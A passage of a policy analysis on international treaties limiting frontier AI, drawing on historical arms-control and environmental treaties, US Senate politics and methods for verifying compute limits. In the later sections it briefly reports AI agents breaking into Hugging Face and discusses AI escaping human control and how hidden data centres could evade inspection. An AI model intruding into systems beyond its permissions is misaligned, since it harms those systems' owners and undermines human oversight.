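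If cutting pollution cost 95.5 instead, it would be worthwhile only for a group of at least 96 countries. A treaty with 96 members could hold because each would know that the treaty would collapse if it left. But even if all 100 countries joined, each would gain only 4.5. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, found that even three countries can be too many to cooperate on some problems, while 200 can be few enough on others. Large groups hold together mainly when cooperation brings little extra benefit.

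The need for consensus is one reason a treaty with many signatures may change very little. Another is that the signatories may have only written down what they would have done anyway. The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, published this doubt about the 1992 climate and biodiversity conventions, each of which about 150 countries signed. The same doubt applies to any AI treaty that gains members quickly.

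A pollution treaty can reduce pollution even if only half the countries join, but a treaty limiting frontier AI may leave the whole danger in place if one capable state keeps racing. Each of the few leading states is therefore essential. This gives them a reason to stay, since leaving would restart the race, but it also means that one refusal can ruin the treaty. With three equal states and a 10% risk, each would need to be about 75% confident in each of the others, compared with 57% when there are only two. This assumes that the other two decide independently and that three racers would have equal odds.

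A participation threshold is a treaty clause that delays its entry into force until enough states, or certain named states, have joined. In the two-state example, a threshold of two lets one state sign first without risking having to hold back alone. It can then use its signature to press the other to join. The clause does not stop states from cheating after the treaty takes effect, and they can all keep racing until it does.

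The Council of Europe's AI convention can enter into force without the United States, because it requires only a set number of ratifications. That kind of threshold would be close to useless for a treaty limiting frontier training, because countries with no frontier developer could meet it on their own. Requiring both the United States and China to ratify would solve this, but would let either one block the treaty and demand concessions for joining. Negotiators could instead require ratification by countries that together own, say, 90% of the world's advanced AI chips. No government would then have a formal veto, though any country with more than 10% of the chips could still block the treaty.

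### Two negotiations at once

Leaders must also satisfy domestic ratifiers while negotiating with a foreign counterpart, which the political scientist Robert Putnam called a two-level game. A country's "win-set", in his terms, is the range of deals its ratifiers would accept. Two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap. Before the Falklands War of 1982, British and Argentine negotiators reached several tentative agreements, but none was acceptable in both countries.

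Strong domestic opposition can help a negotiator. An American president who needs the votes of 67 senators can tell China that a treaty without inspections would fail in the Senate, however much he wanted it. China would then have to accept inspections or go without a treaty. The argument works only if China believes it, and public votes and polls make it fairly easy to check. Xi would find it harder to prove that opposition at home limited what he could accept, because outsiders see little of the disputes inside his government.

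If domestic opposition is too strong, there may be no deal that both sides would accept. Suppose the Senate would reject any treaty that relaxed chip controls and China would reject any treaty that kept them. Diplomats could then reach a deal only by changing somebody's mind or adding another benefit. A leader can also sign in good faith and then fail to get the votes to ratify the treaty or put it into domestic law. China might reasonably treat that risk like a risk of cheating, since the United States could still race in either case.

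Foreign pressure can also strengthen people who already want a policy but are losing the argument at home. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, where Germany agreed to spend more, Japan to aim for faster growth and the United States to stop holding down domestic oil prices. In each government, a powerful minority already favoured what the other governments demanded. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, acted reluctant in public but "let himself be pushed" into a policy he privately preferred. American officials invited other governments to press them harder on oil imports. The governments carried out almost everything they had promised.

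Putnam thinks the 1978 Bonn summit deal needed both foreign pressure and domestic minorities who already supported its terms. Both Congress and the Chinese government include people who worry about losing control of AI. A serious Chinese offer of equal limits, with inspections, would help the worried members of Congress answer the objection that China will never stop. An American offer could do the same for worried officials in Beijing. But opponents would probably resist an AI treaty harder than the Bonn deal, because governments could later adjust the spending and energy prices agreed at Bonn, while a mistake about superintelligence might be permanent.

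Domestic opponents can also give the foreign side a reason to wait. During the 1968 Paris peace talks on the Vietnam War, Richard Nixon's presidential campaign privately encouraged South Vietnam to hold out for better terms under a Republican president. *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations* (Milne, 2011) uses archival research on these talks to challenge Putnam's theory of two-level games, so the theory is a better guide to some negotiations than to others. In an AI negotiation, China might hold out if it expected a better offer from a Democrat in 2029, or refuse a concession if it expected the next president to withdraw from the deal.

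### Would a treaty reward cheats?

Critics worry that some governments would secretly continue the banned work while honest ones stopped. Cheating would also be harder in an open society like the United States, where employees can leak documents and journalists can publish them at much less risk than in China. If the United States complied because it had to and China did not comply, the treaty could bring about the Chinese victory it was meant to prevent.

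A treaty's supporters can reply that secret programmes may exist without a treaty too, and that inspectors would make them harder to hide. How quickly inspectors need to detect cheating depends on how long a cheating state needs to build a decisive lead. If it needs two years and inspectors usually find a secret data centre within six months, the other states have time to respond. If it needs only a few weeks, as some people expect once AI can improve itself, the critics are right about any treaty that relies on slow inspections.

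Inspections can't stop a government that openly breaks the rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, relies on enforcement and on preventing the spread of the means to build superintelligence to deal with that problem. Aarne and Petrie add that a treaty based only on inspection could collapse suddenly, because its members would still own huge numbers of chips they could use for forbidden work. Restrictions built into the chips would prevent this, but a state that bypassed them could pull ahead while its rivals' chips were still restricted.

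The draft treaty would start with transparency and trust-building measures and add strict limits later. An honest state would have less to lose at first, and each side could test the other on small commitments. This sequence also takes time, which is a serious drawback if dangerous systems are only a few years away.

### Would it freeze an unequal order?

A limit that made the American lead permanent would hold back every other country as well as China. Governments without frontier AI might also suspect that the leaders wanted to protect their profits as much as humanity. An expiry date could ease these concerns, but the draft treaty has none. It is meant to last until conditions are no longer catastrophically dangerous, and the states that decide when to end it could be the ones that benefit from keeping it.

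Other governments could get something in return for joining. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals for joint research laboratories and for sharing the benefits of AI with members. Sharing finished products, such as new medicines, fits well with a limit on training. Sharing the most capable models would be more generous but would give more countries the technology the treaty is supposed to control.

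Even an unequal treaty could leave some states better off than no treaty, since the world would be unequal without one too. Brazil, for example, has almost no chance of winning a race to superintelligence but would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else. This argument is weaker for China, which might still win. China would probably want either a way to catch up or compensation for giving up the race.

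### Would it concentrate power?

Officials enforcing a worldwide limit would have the same power over chips as officials enforcing a national one, but across borders. A government that controlled those officials could hold back its rivals' economies or spy on their companies. The danger is greatest if the rules are built into the chips, because whoever can change the rules can affect every data centre at once.

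Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring the major powers to approve new rules, and guaranteeing that anyone may always use chips for small-scale computing. But they show that a safe veto is hard to design. If chips stop working when their rules expire, a single government could refuse to approve an extension until the others met its demands. If two out of three governments can approve an extension, those two can act together against the third. If one government can approve it alone, that government could secretly keep using old rules that the others had agreed to tighten.

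An AI race could also concentrate power, which is a good reason to have some international authority, but not to give it more power than it needs. A fixed limit on training leaves officials less room for favouritism than having them approve each model. Governments that fear abuse should therefore prefer a fixed limit, even though it will sometimes block a harmless model.

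## What do earlier treaties show about winning over rivals and opposition parties?

Rival governments have accepted binding limits on dangerous technology when they had little use for what they gave up, or when staying out was worse for them than joining. Inspections made the limits more reliable but did not persuade rivals who expected the limits to leave them worse off. Republicans in the US Senate have supported treaties most readily when a Republican president had backed them or when industry and the military saw little to lose.

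The seven cases below contrast on purpose, so they can show how a treaty succeeds or fails but not how often.

| Treaty | Why rivals joined or refused | Checks | What outsiders lost | US Senate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | The Soviet Union would not open up before the Americans disarmed | International ownership of mines and plants | Never took effect | No vote |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Both superpowers wanted to stop others from getting the bomb | Inspections in states without nuclear weapons | Much of their nuclear trade | 83–15 |
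| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | The weapons seemed of little use, and nobody would inspect | None | Almost nothing | 90–0 |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Substitutes, extra time and money for poorer countries | National reports and measurements of the air | Trade in the chemicals and some products | 83–0 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | The two largest owners already planned to destroy their stocks | Inspections of military and private sites | Trade in some chemicals | 74–26 |
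| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 | The five recognised nuclear powers signed, but India refused | Sensors worldwide; inspections once in force | Nothing | 48–51 |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | China and India joined without having to cut emissions | National reports, reviewed by experts | Almost nothing | 95–0 for a resolution against such terms; no vote on the treaty |

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage every uranium mine and every plant able to make bomb material. The officials and scientists who developed the idea thought inspection by itself would fail, because an inspector who found a national plant would have to guess what its owner intended. If the authority alone could run such plants, any other plant would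 prove cheating. Baruch added that no country should be able to veto its own punishment for breaking the rules.

Under Baruch's plan, the United States would have given up its bombs only once the international authority was working. The Soviet Union would have had to stop its own bomb programme and admit foreign inspectors while the Americans still had their weapons. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, with controls later, so the Americans would have disarmed without knowing whether Stalin had stopped his programme. The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by 10 votes to 0 in December 1946, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

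Better terms might not have helped, since Stalin had ordered a crash programme before the talks began. But the 1946 dispute, which a thorough verification plan did not settle, closely resembles the one between Washington and Beijing over who would be ahead when a limit on AI took effect.

### An unequal treaty that most states joined

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the five countries that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their arsenals, and bars all other members from acquiring one. In return, the others get access to civil nuclear technology and a promise that the five will negotiate in good faith about disarmament. Almost every country has joined. Many had no bomb programme to give up, and the treaty gave them some assurance that their neighbours would not start one.

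The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated much of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty together at the height of the Cold War because neither wanted other countries, such as West Germany, to have their own nuclear weapons. The treaty did not require either of them to give up any weapons. The United States and China would probably also find it easier to agree to keep other countries away from frontier AI than to limit themselves. But such a deal would do little about catastrophic risk while those two build the most capable models.

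Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors check civil nuclear material in member countries without nuclear weapons. Iraq still hid a weapons programme from them until its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, after which governments agreed to give inspectors wider powers. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. The main suppliers restricted nuclear trade with non-members, but such a penalty lasts only as long as the suppliers want to keep it. In 2008 they exempted India, largely because the United States wanted closer relations with it.

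Lyndon Johnson, a Democrat, signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the Senate put off its vote after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968. Richard Nixon, then the Republican candidate for president, favoured the delay. Once in office, he asked the Senate to approve the treaty, which it did in March 1969 by 83 votes to 15.

### A ban without inspections

Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for a treaty, partly because a country with nuclear weapons had little military use for them. The Biological Weapons Convention therefore required the United States to give up almost nothing. The Senate approved it 90 to 0 in December 1974 (Voteview, *93rd Congress > Senate > Vote 1117*).

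The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's sponsors, but after signing, it secretly expanded its biological weapons programme to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

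A unanimous Senate vote is therefore poor evidence that a treaty will work. Governments could agree quickly on Dario Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to make biological weapons, but without inspections they could break it as easily as this convention.

### Two environmental treaties

The Montreal Protocol limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, because they destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Senate Ratifies Pact on Ozone* that the Senate approved it by 83 to 0 on 14 March 1988, after two minutes of debate. American negotiators consulted closely with Congress, industry and environmental groups during the talks, according to a State Department memo in the National Security Archive.

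The treaty also served American interests. DuPont, the largest producer, began supporting worldwide limits in 1986, probably in part because it expected to sell the replacements. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the country about $21 billion and save it more than $3 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from cancer over many decades. By the agency's estimate, the United States would have gained a great deal even by acting alone.

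Other countries needed more persuading. The protocol banned imports of the chemicals from countries that had not joined, and later banned imports of some products that contained them. A trade ban by a small group of countries could not have put much pressure on the rest. Ronald Reagan said in a statement published by the Reagan Library (1988) that the protocol would enter into force only when at least 11 countries with two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals had ratified it.

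The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to make the cuts, but China and India still stayed out because they did not want to pay more for substitutes. In 1990 a conference in London created a fund to cover poorer countries' costs. It started with $160 million for three years, with another $80 million to be added if China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992. President Bush also needed Senate approval for the changes agreed in London, as his *Message to the Senate Transmitting an Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (1991) shows.

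Each government reports its own figures, but scientists can check the total by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported new emissions of a banned CFC and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell after the Chinese authorities cracked down.

The Kyoto Protocol, which limited greenhouse gases, had no comparable trade ban and threatened a much larger part of the economy. Five months before governments agreed on its text, the Senate told Bill Clinton in the Byrd–Hagel resolution that it opposed any agreement that limited rich countries' emissions without setting limits for developing countries in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997) lists 95 votes in favour, none against and five senators not voting.

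The 95 senators who voted for the Byrd-Hagel resolution had different aims. Ted Kennedy and John Kerry wanted action on climate change, while Jesse Helms distrusted most treaties. Clinton's negotiators might have used the vote to demand more from China and India, but the final Kyoto Protocol set no emissions limits for either country. The United States signed it anyway in 1998, but Clinton never submitted it to the Senate, and George W. Bush abandoned it in 2001.

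Kyoto also shows how a participation threshold can give one country bargaining power. To take effect, the protocol had to be ratified by countries that produced 55% of the industrial world's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States withdrew, the others could not reach that figure without Russia. Russia won European support for joining the World Trade Organization before ratifying in 2004.

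A treaty that limited AI training in the United States but not in China would face the Byrd–Hagel objection, probably from both parties again.

### How the chemical weapons treaty won Republican votes

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the production, possession and use of poison gas. Reagan's government negotiated it and George H. W. Bush's government signed it. The United States had already committed itself in 1985 to destroying its stockpile, and the Pentagon had concluded that it no longer needed gas to deter attacks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cohen, Albright Lobby for Chemical Arms Pact*. The treaty nearly failed in the Senate even though it mainly required other countries to do the same.

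This account of how the US Senate ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) comes largely from people who campaigned for the treaty, including John Parachini, who ran a coalition of supporting groups. Parachini (1997), in *U.S. Senate Ratification of the CWC*, blames Clinton for wasting his first two years, when Democrats controlled the Senate. Republicans won control in 1994, and Jesse Helms became chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee. In late 1995 he stopped the committee's work on all treaties because he wanted to reorganise the State Department, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Ratification Timeline*. A planned vote fell through in September 1996, when Republicans refused to give Clinton a victory weeks before he faced their candidate, Bob Dole, in the presidential election.

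The politics then changed in October 1996, when the 65th country ratified and started a 180-day countdown to entry into force. If the United States missed the date, its chemical companies would face trade penalties under a treaty that their own government had promoted. The industry's trade association lobbied hard for approval, although inspectors would visit its members' plants. Seventeen retired commanders signed a letter of support. Madeleine Albright, the new secretary of state, got public endorsements from Bush and his former secretary of state, and gave a lecture in Helms's home state to win his goodwill.

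Krepon, Smithson and Parachini argue in *The Battle to Obtain U.S. Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) that the deadline also helped the treaty's critics, because Clinton conceded more as it approached. Trent Lott, the Republican leader, obtained 28 conditions on ratification. Helms released the treaty from his committee after Clinton agreed to merge three foreign policy agencies into the State Department, a change unrelated to chemical weapons. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 (Clinton, *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, 1997).

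The resolution passed by the U.S. Senate (1997) sets out the concessions. The president had to certify that the treaty did not oblige the United States to weaken its export controls, and the defence secretary had to strengthen the armed forces' protection against gas. If another member's violation lasted more than a year, the president had to ask the Senate whether it still supported membership. The Senate approved the treaty even though the resolution noted the intelligence agencies' "low level of confidence" that they could monitor it. These senators accepted imperfect verification as long as the country kept its defences and had a procedure for responding to violations.

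Some of the conditions the U.S. Senate attached to the Chemical Weapons Convention had drawbacks. One forbids inspectors to send samples taken in the United States to foreign laboratories. Krepon and colleagues feared that China, Russia and Iran would copy it, which would make cheating in those countries harder to prove. They attribute the condition more to a concession White House staff volunteered than to Republican pressure.

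Senate Republicans voted 29 to 26 in favour of the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and all 45 Democrats voted yes, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 51*. A poll two months earlier had found that 84% of Americans favoured the treaty. Large majorities for AI safety in the polls could likewise fail to persuade almost half of Republican senators. A Democrat who became president in 2029 would do well to submit an AI treaty early, before the midterm elections could change who controls the Senate.

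### How the test ban lost them

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear test explosions. On 13 October 1999, the US Senate rejected it with 48 votes in favour and 51 against, 19 votes short of the required two thirds (Congressional Record, *Closing Remarks of Debate and Roll Call Vote*, 1999). Only four Republicans voted for it. According to Dannheisser's *Senate Rejection of Treaty Leaves Much Unresolved* (1999), it was the first arms control agreement of the nuclear age that the Senate had rejected.

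Jesse Helms, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, had refused to act on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty for two years while Democrats demanded a vote. Then Majority Leader Trent Lott, who opposed the treaty, offered them one. FYI's *Vote Scheduled on Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999) noted that a majority party can schedule a vote when the numbers suit it. Democrats turned down the first date, accepted another a few days later and found they were far short of the 67 votes needed to approve the treaty. Sixty-two senators signed a letter asking for a postponement, but a single objection was enough to prevent it. Even Robert Byrd, a Democrat, voted "present". The Congressional Record shows that he had asked for 15 minutes to speak before a procedural vote and that Lott had objected. Senators had bargained for months over conditions for the chemical weapons treaty, but the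 test ban's supporters had no time to do the same.

Opponents also objected to the treaty itself, doubting that monitors could detect small explosions and that the United States could keep its warheads reliable without testing them. Many still wanted the country to continue its voluntary halt to tests, according to International Information Programs' *Congressional Report* (1999). Senators could likewise accept a voluntary pause on AI but reject a binding one, because the country could end only the voluntary pause at any time.

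US senators faced no deadline for ratifying the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. It has stayed out of force for three decades because 44 named states, all of which had nuclear reactors in the 1990s, must ratify it first. Britain, China and Russia had wanted the list to include India, Pakistan and Israel, so that those three could not stay outside while others gave up testing. India refused to sign. The United States has never ratified the treaty, and after Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, nine of the 44 ratifications were missing.

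The US Senate's rejection of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty did less harm than the treaty's supporters expected. The Friends Committee on National Legislation's *Senate Defeat of Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999) warned that other countries would be tempted to test. Over the next 25 years, only North Korea is known to have set off a nuclear explosion. Governments built most of the treaty's sensor network without waiting for it to enter into force, and the network detected the North Korean tests. The United States and China could likewise start monitoring data centres before they agreed on a limit.

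Democratic presidents have won Republican votes for other treaties, usually by making concessions. In 1963 John F. Kennedy accepted four "safeguards" to satisfy Everett Dirksen, the Senate Republican leader, that a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere would not weaken the country. In 2010, 13 Republicans helped Barack Obama pass New START, an arms treaty with Russia, by 71 to 26, after he had promised about $85 billion over ten years for nuclear weapons facilities. For AI, a similar concession might be more money for cyber defence and protecting models from theft.

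### How far does AI resemble these cases?

The greatest difference between frontier AI and what earlier treaties restricted is its commercial value. The American military could do without poison gas, and chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs. Frontier AI is the main product of some very valuable companies, and the American and Chinese governments both expect it to strengthen their economies and armed forces. The Kyoto Protocol may be the closest match in economic cost, but the comparison probably exaggerates the immediate loss, because companies could keep selling their existing models under a limit on training.

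The nuclear bargain, which offered countries technology in exchange for restraint, is also harder to copy for AI. Power stations and bombs generally need uranium enriched to very different levels, and inspectors can measure the difference. Frontier models have no such line between useful and dangerous abilities.

Private companies develop most frontier AI, whereas governments made and owned nuclear weapons, so the best precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which sends inspectors into private plants and lets the owners protect trade secrets. But AI companies have more to fear from an inspector who leaks, because anyone who copied a model's weights would have the whole product. They are also less united than the chemical industry was, since they have funded both sides of the debate over regulation.

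AI changes much faster than the technologies covered by the older treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years to enter into force after it opened for signature, and a limit on the computing power used to train AI could become useless in that time. Developers need less computing power each year to reach a given level of ability, so a treaty would have to keep lowering its limit. The Montreal Protocol offers a partial solution. Its members can vote to tighten limits on chemicals already on its list without a new round of ratifications. But the US Senate might reject such a clause in an AI treaty. In 1997 it insisted on approving every amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention, and letting foreign governments lower a limit on American AI companies would look like a bigger loss of control.

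People also disagree about whether AI poses a catastrophic danger. Nobody doubted in 1946 that an atomic bomb could destroy a city, and everyone knew what gas had done to soldiers in the First World War. The Montreal Protocol is a more encouraging comparison, because governments signed it in September 1987, before scientists had confirmed that CFCs caused the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. But scientists had already measured the hole, and laboratory work since 1974 had suggested that CFCs threatened the ozone layer. No instrument can measure how close an AI system is to escaping human control, and politicians draw very different conclusions from the Hugging Face break-in.

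Governments do not have to agree completely about a danger to sign a treaty. China and India joined the Montreal Protocol once it offered them money and threatened to restrict their trade. Similar offers and threats could bring a doubtful government into an AI treaty, though they might not be enough to keep it from cheating.

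## By which routes could all the major AI powers be brought in?

No existing proposal for limiting AI training could win the support of both the US and Chinese governments, given their positions in early December 2026. A ban on a few uses of AI has a better chance, but it would do little to stop developers losing control of their models. The table compares the main routes.

| Route | Who starts | What it limits | How members check | Treatment of outsiders | What has to be true politically |
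|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China agreement, later opened to others | Washington and Beijing | Large training runs; research on better algorithms and chips | Chip register, inspectors, spying | No chips; sanctions; force as a last resort | Both leaders fear superintelligence more than they fear losing the race |
| Treaty with a conditional pause | States with AI safety institutes, and both leaders | Models that auditors find too risky | Audits, reports from cloud companies, inspections | Possibly trade restrictions | Governments trust each other's auditors |
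| Middle-power coalition | States such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands | Superintelligence projects anywhere | Chip records and members' intelligence | Economic pressure, even on the two leaders | Members can withstand retaliation |
| Ban on a few uses | Any large group of governments | Named uses, such as AI attacks on power grids | Mostly investigation afterwards | Little beyond criticism | Governments have little need of what they give up |
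| Deterrence without a treaty | Each power alone | Any project that threatens to dominate | Spying | No members, so no outsiders | Sabotage works and does not start a war |

### A US–China agreement opened to others

The most detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction unless developers first learn to control it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes an executive council formed by the United States and China, each with a veto. The rules for a training run would depend on how many computing operations it uses.

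| Operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No permission needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run on site, and the developer may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |

The ceiling on training operations is a hundredth of the threshold at which the FRONTIER Act would begin to apply in the United States. DeepSeek used about four times as many operations as the ceiling allows to train R1, which it released in January 2025. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones on that scale.

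Owners would have to declare any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and let inspectors in. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger site, where they would still own them and could use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take roughly two years to reach the ceiling, so the rule would affect few hobbyists.

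The draft also bans research into better training methods and better AI chips. It acknowledges that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argues that a limit on computation alone would soon stop working, because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. The ban is probably the hardest clause to enforce, because a few people with ordinary computers could break it.

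A government that stayed out could not buy AI chips from members. If it began building superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, sabotage its data centres and, as a last resort, bomb them. A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but would have to surrender or disable its large clusters first. Taiwan, which many governments do not recognise as a state, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

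Critics object that some country would refuse to join and would build superintelligence anyway. MIRI replies that the agreement does not need every country, as long as its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. This reply is convincing for a country that has to import its chips, but weaker for one that has a large stockpile of them or algorithms so efficient that a small stockpile is enough.

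Mistrust between the two founders is a bigger problem. MIRI's *The Coalition* argues that even warring factions have united for a time against an immediate common threat. But both sides have to believe in the threat, and Trump has called it a hoax. The draft also concedes that its plan gives up the American lead in AI, which Trump says he wants to protect above all.

### What inspectors could find

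Governments cannot yet reliably measure how dangerous a model is, so most proposals limit the size of training runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends excluding computers too weak for a large run from checks and verifying that nobody uses the rest for one. Inspectors would therefore look for clusters, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) defines as interconnected collections of AI servers and their support equipment.

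| Method | What it finds | What it misses | Ready now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips from factory and sales records | Who bought most of the chips | Smuggled and resold chips; where buyers keep them | Largely, if governments demand the records |
| Satellite images | Sites with about 10,000 H100s or more | Smaller or disguised sites | Yes |
| Inspecting data centres | How many chips a site has, and signs of large training runs | Sites that nobody has declared or discovered | Yes with inspectors on site; secure monitoring inside the chips may take years |
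| Declaring large training runs | What developers say they are training, which inspectors can partly check by repeating the work | Secret runs, and small runs that use efficient algorithms | Reporting is ready; proof that a report is complete is not |
| Protecting whistleblowers | Secret projects with many staff | Small, loyal teams and people too frightened to talk | Legal protection could start at once |

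New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them or the specialised memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that governments could track new chips and monitor known data centres but would struggle to find hidden ones.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Epoch has matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings, though it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the remaining chips, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. If those chips were as fast as H100s, 1% of them in one building could finish a training run at MIRI's prohibited level in little more than a day.

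Cooling equipment reveals large data centres. A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or water-cooled machinery that are unusual for a building of its size. One with 1,000 chips can use the kind of air-cooled units found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container. Electricity records are of limited help because aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw a lot of power day and night.

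The figure of 10,000 comes from a single analysis of public satellite images. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites, and a government trying to hide a site could conceal a larger one. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody could completely rule out a hidden site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, although the larger ones would be hard to conceal.

Improving algorithms make all of this harder every year. If the threefold yearly gain continued, about 1,100 chips could do in two years what 10,000 do now. Satellites would probably not detect a site that small.

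Inside a known data centre, inspectors could watch the machines with tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work. They could also replace the fast connections between chips with slow ones, which would let the owner run existing models but not train large new ones. As a last resort, they could cut the power. Checking what an existing model is used for is much harder. MIRI's team considered this a smaller problem in 2025 because they doubted the models of the time could contribute much to building superintelligence. AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones, so the problem has grown.

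Whistleblowers could reveal violations that satellites cannot detect. MIRI's draft voids any secrecy contract that would stop employees from reporting violations, and obliges members to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The draft estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to building frontier models. A government could monitor a group that small, but it could also persuade or frighten many of them into silence.

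### A treaty with a conditional pause

*International Agreements on AI Safety*, by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, proposes a treaty that would let most development continue. Developers of models above a computing threshold would have to accept audits from the start. If a government's AI safety institute found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, that government would have to make the developer pause work on it.

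The proposal does not list warning signs that would trigger a pause, and it leaves the institutes to set the computing threshold. This makes the treaty easier to sign but harder to apply. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, one institute might have called the model too dangerous to develop further, while another might have blamed poor test security and asked for improvements.

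Tests of AI models are also unreliable. A small change in how testers word a question can alter the result, and Britain's institute has said its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti points out that a model that can answer biology questions may not be able to help an amateur make a weapon. He recommends tests whose results would persuade almost anyone, such as a controlled trial in which non-experts try to make a bioweapon with and without AI. Others want developers to prove that their models are safe, but admit that nobody yet knows how to do this fully.

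MIRI's team oppose waiting for evidence at all, arguing that nobody can predict when a model will become dangerous and that controls become much more intrusive once a dangerous model exists. Scholefield and her co-authors agree that prevention would be better, but suspect that governments will act only after something has gone wrong. They therefore want companies to report incidents now, partly to build support for stronger measures. The dispute is essentially about whether a serious but survivable accident will come before an unsurvivable one. The break-in, a warning of sorts, has not yet led to a limit on training.

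The treaty would also require governments to trust each other's institutes. An institute may only be able to examine the inner workings of models in its own country, in which case China would have to accept an American institute's verdict on OpenAI's models, and the United States would have to accept a Chinese institute's verdict on DeepSeek's. In early 2025 China had no official national institute, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work.

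### Can middle powers force the issue?

Some campaigners want middle powers to act first because neither the United States nor China will. The middle powers would agree to oppose superintelligence projects anywhere and press both countries to stop. They have good reason to, since a catastrophe would kill their citizens too, and even a safe superintelligence could let whichever country owned it dominate them.

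Their best leverage is the chip supply. Dutch, Taiwanese, South Korean and Japanese companies could together cut off new AI chips to both leaders. But an embargo would not affect the 20 million or so chips already owned, and it would severely damage the companies that imposed it. The United States also has leverage over them, because Taiwan, South Korea and Japan depend on it for their defence, and ASML's most advanced machines contain light sources made in California.

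Critics expect Washington to break such a coalition by making separate offers and threats to each member until one gives in. Supporters suggest sharing the burden of retaliation and imposing heavy penalties on any member that leaves. They also accept that the plan would fail unless member governments were deeply convinced of the danger. The penalties might keep a wavering member from leaving, but would give a cautious government another reason not to join.

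Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, has suggested almost the opposite strategy, in which allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea help the United States beat China and use America's need for them to avoid being left behind. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) puts more weight on independence. It argues that middle powers cannot match the two leaders but need enough capacity and choice of supplier to bargain with them, and that their best opportunity is in AI for industry and physical machines.

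A government could build up its own capacity under any of these strategies, but it could not use the same leverage for two of them. If the Netherlands promised ASML's machines to the United States as a loyal ally, it could hardly threaten to withhold them to stop an American project. Forethought's plan would probably also speed up the race that the coalition is supposed to end.

### Banning a few uses

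A universal ban could be limited to a few uses of AI that almost every government says it opposes. MIRI's team suggests that the American and Chinese leaders start with a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. Dario Amodei has proposed a similarly narrow ban on making biological weapons with AI.

In 1995, governments agreed not to use or transfer lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had made much use of them. MIRI's team note that the agreement does not ban testing such lasers, so it is a poor model for superintelligence, where the danger could begin in the laboratory.

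Such promises are hard to check. After a blackout, investigators would have to show who was behind the attack on the grid and that AI had carried it out. American officials already accuse Chinese state hackers of breaking into American infrastructure to disrupt it in a war, so Congress would be unlikely to take a Chinese promise on trust.

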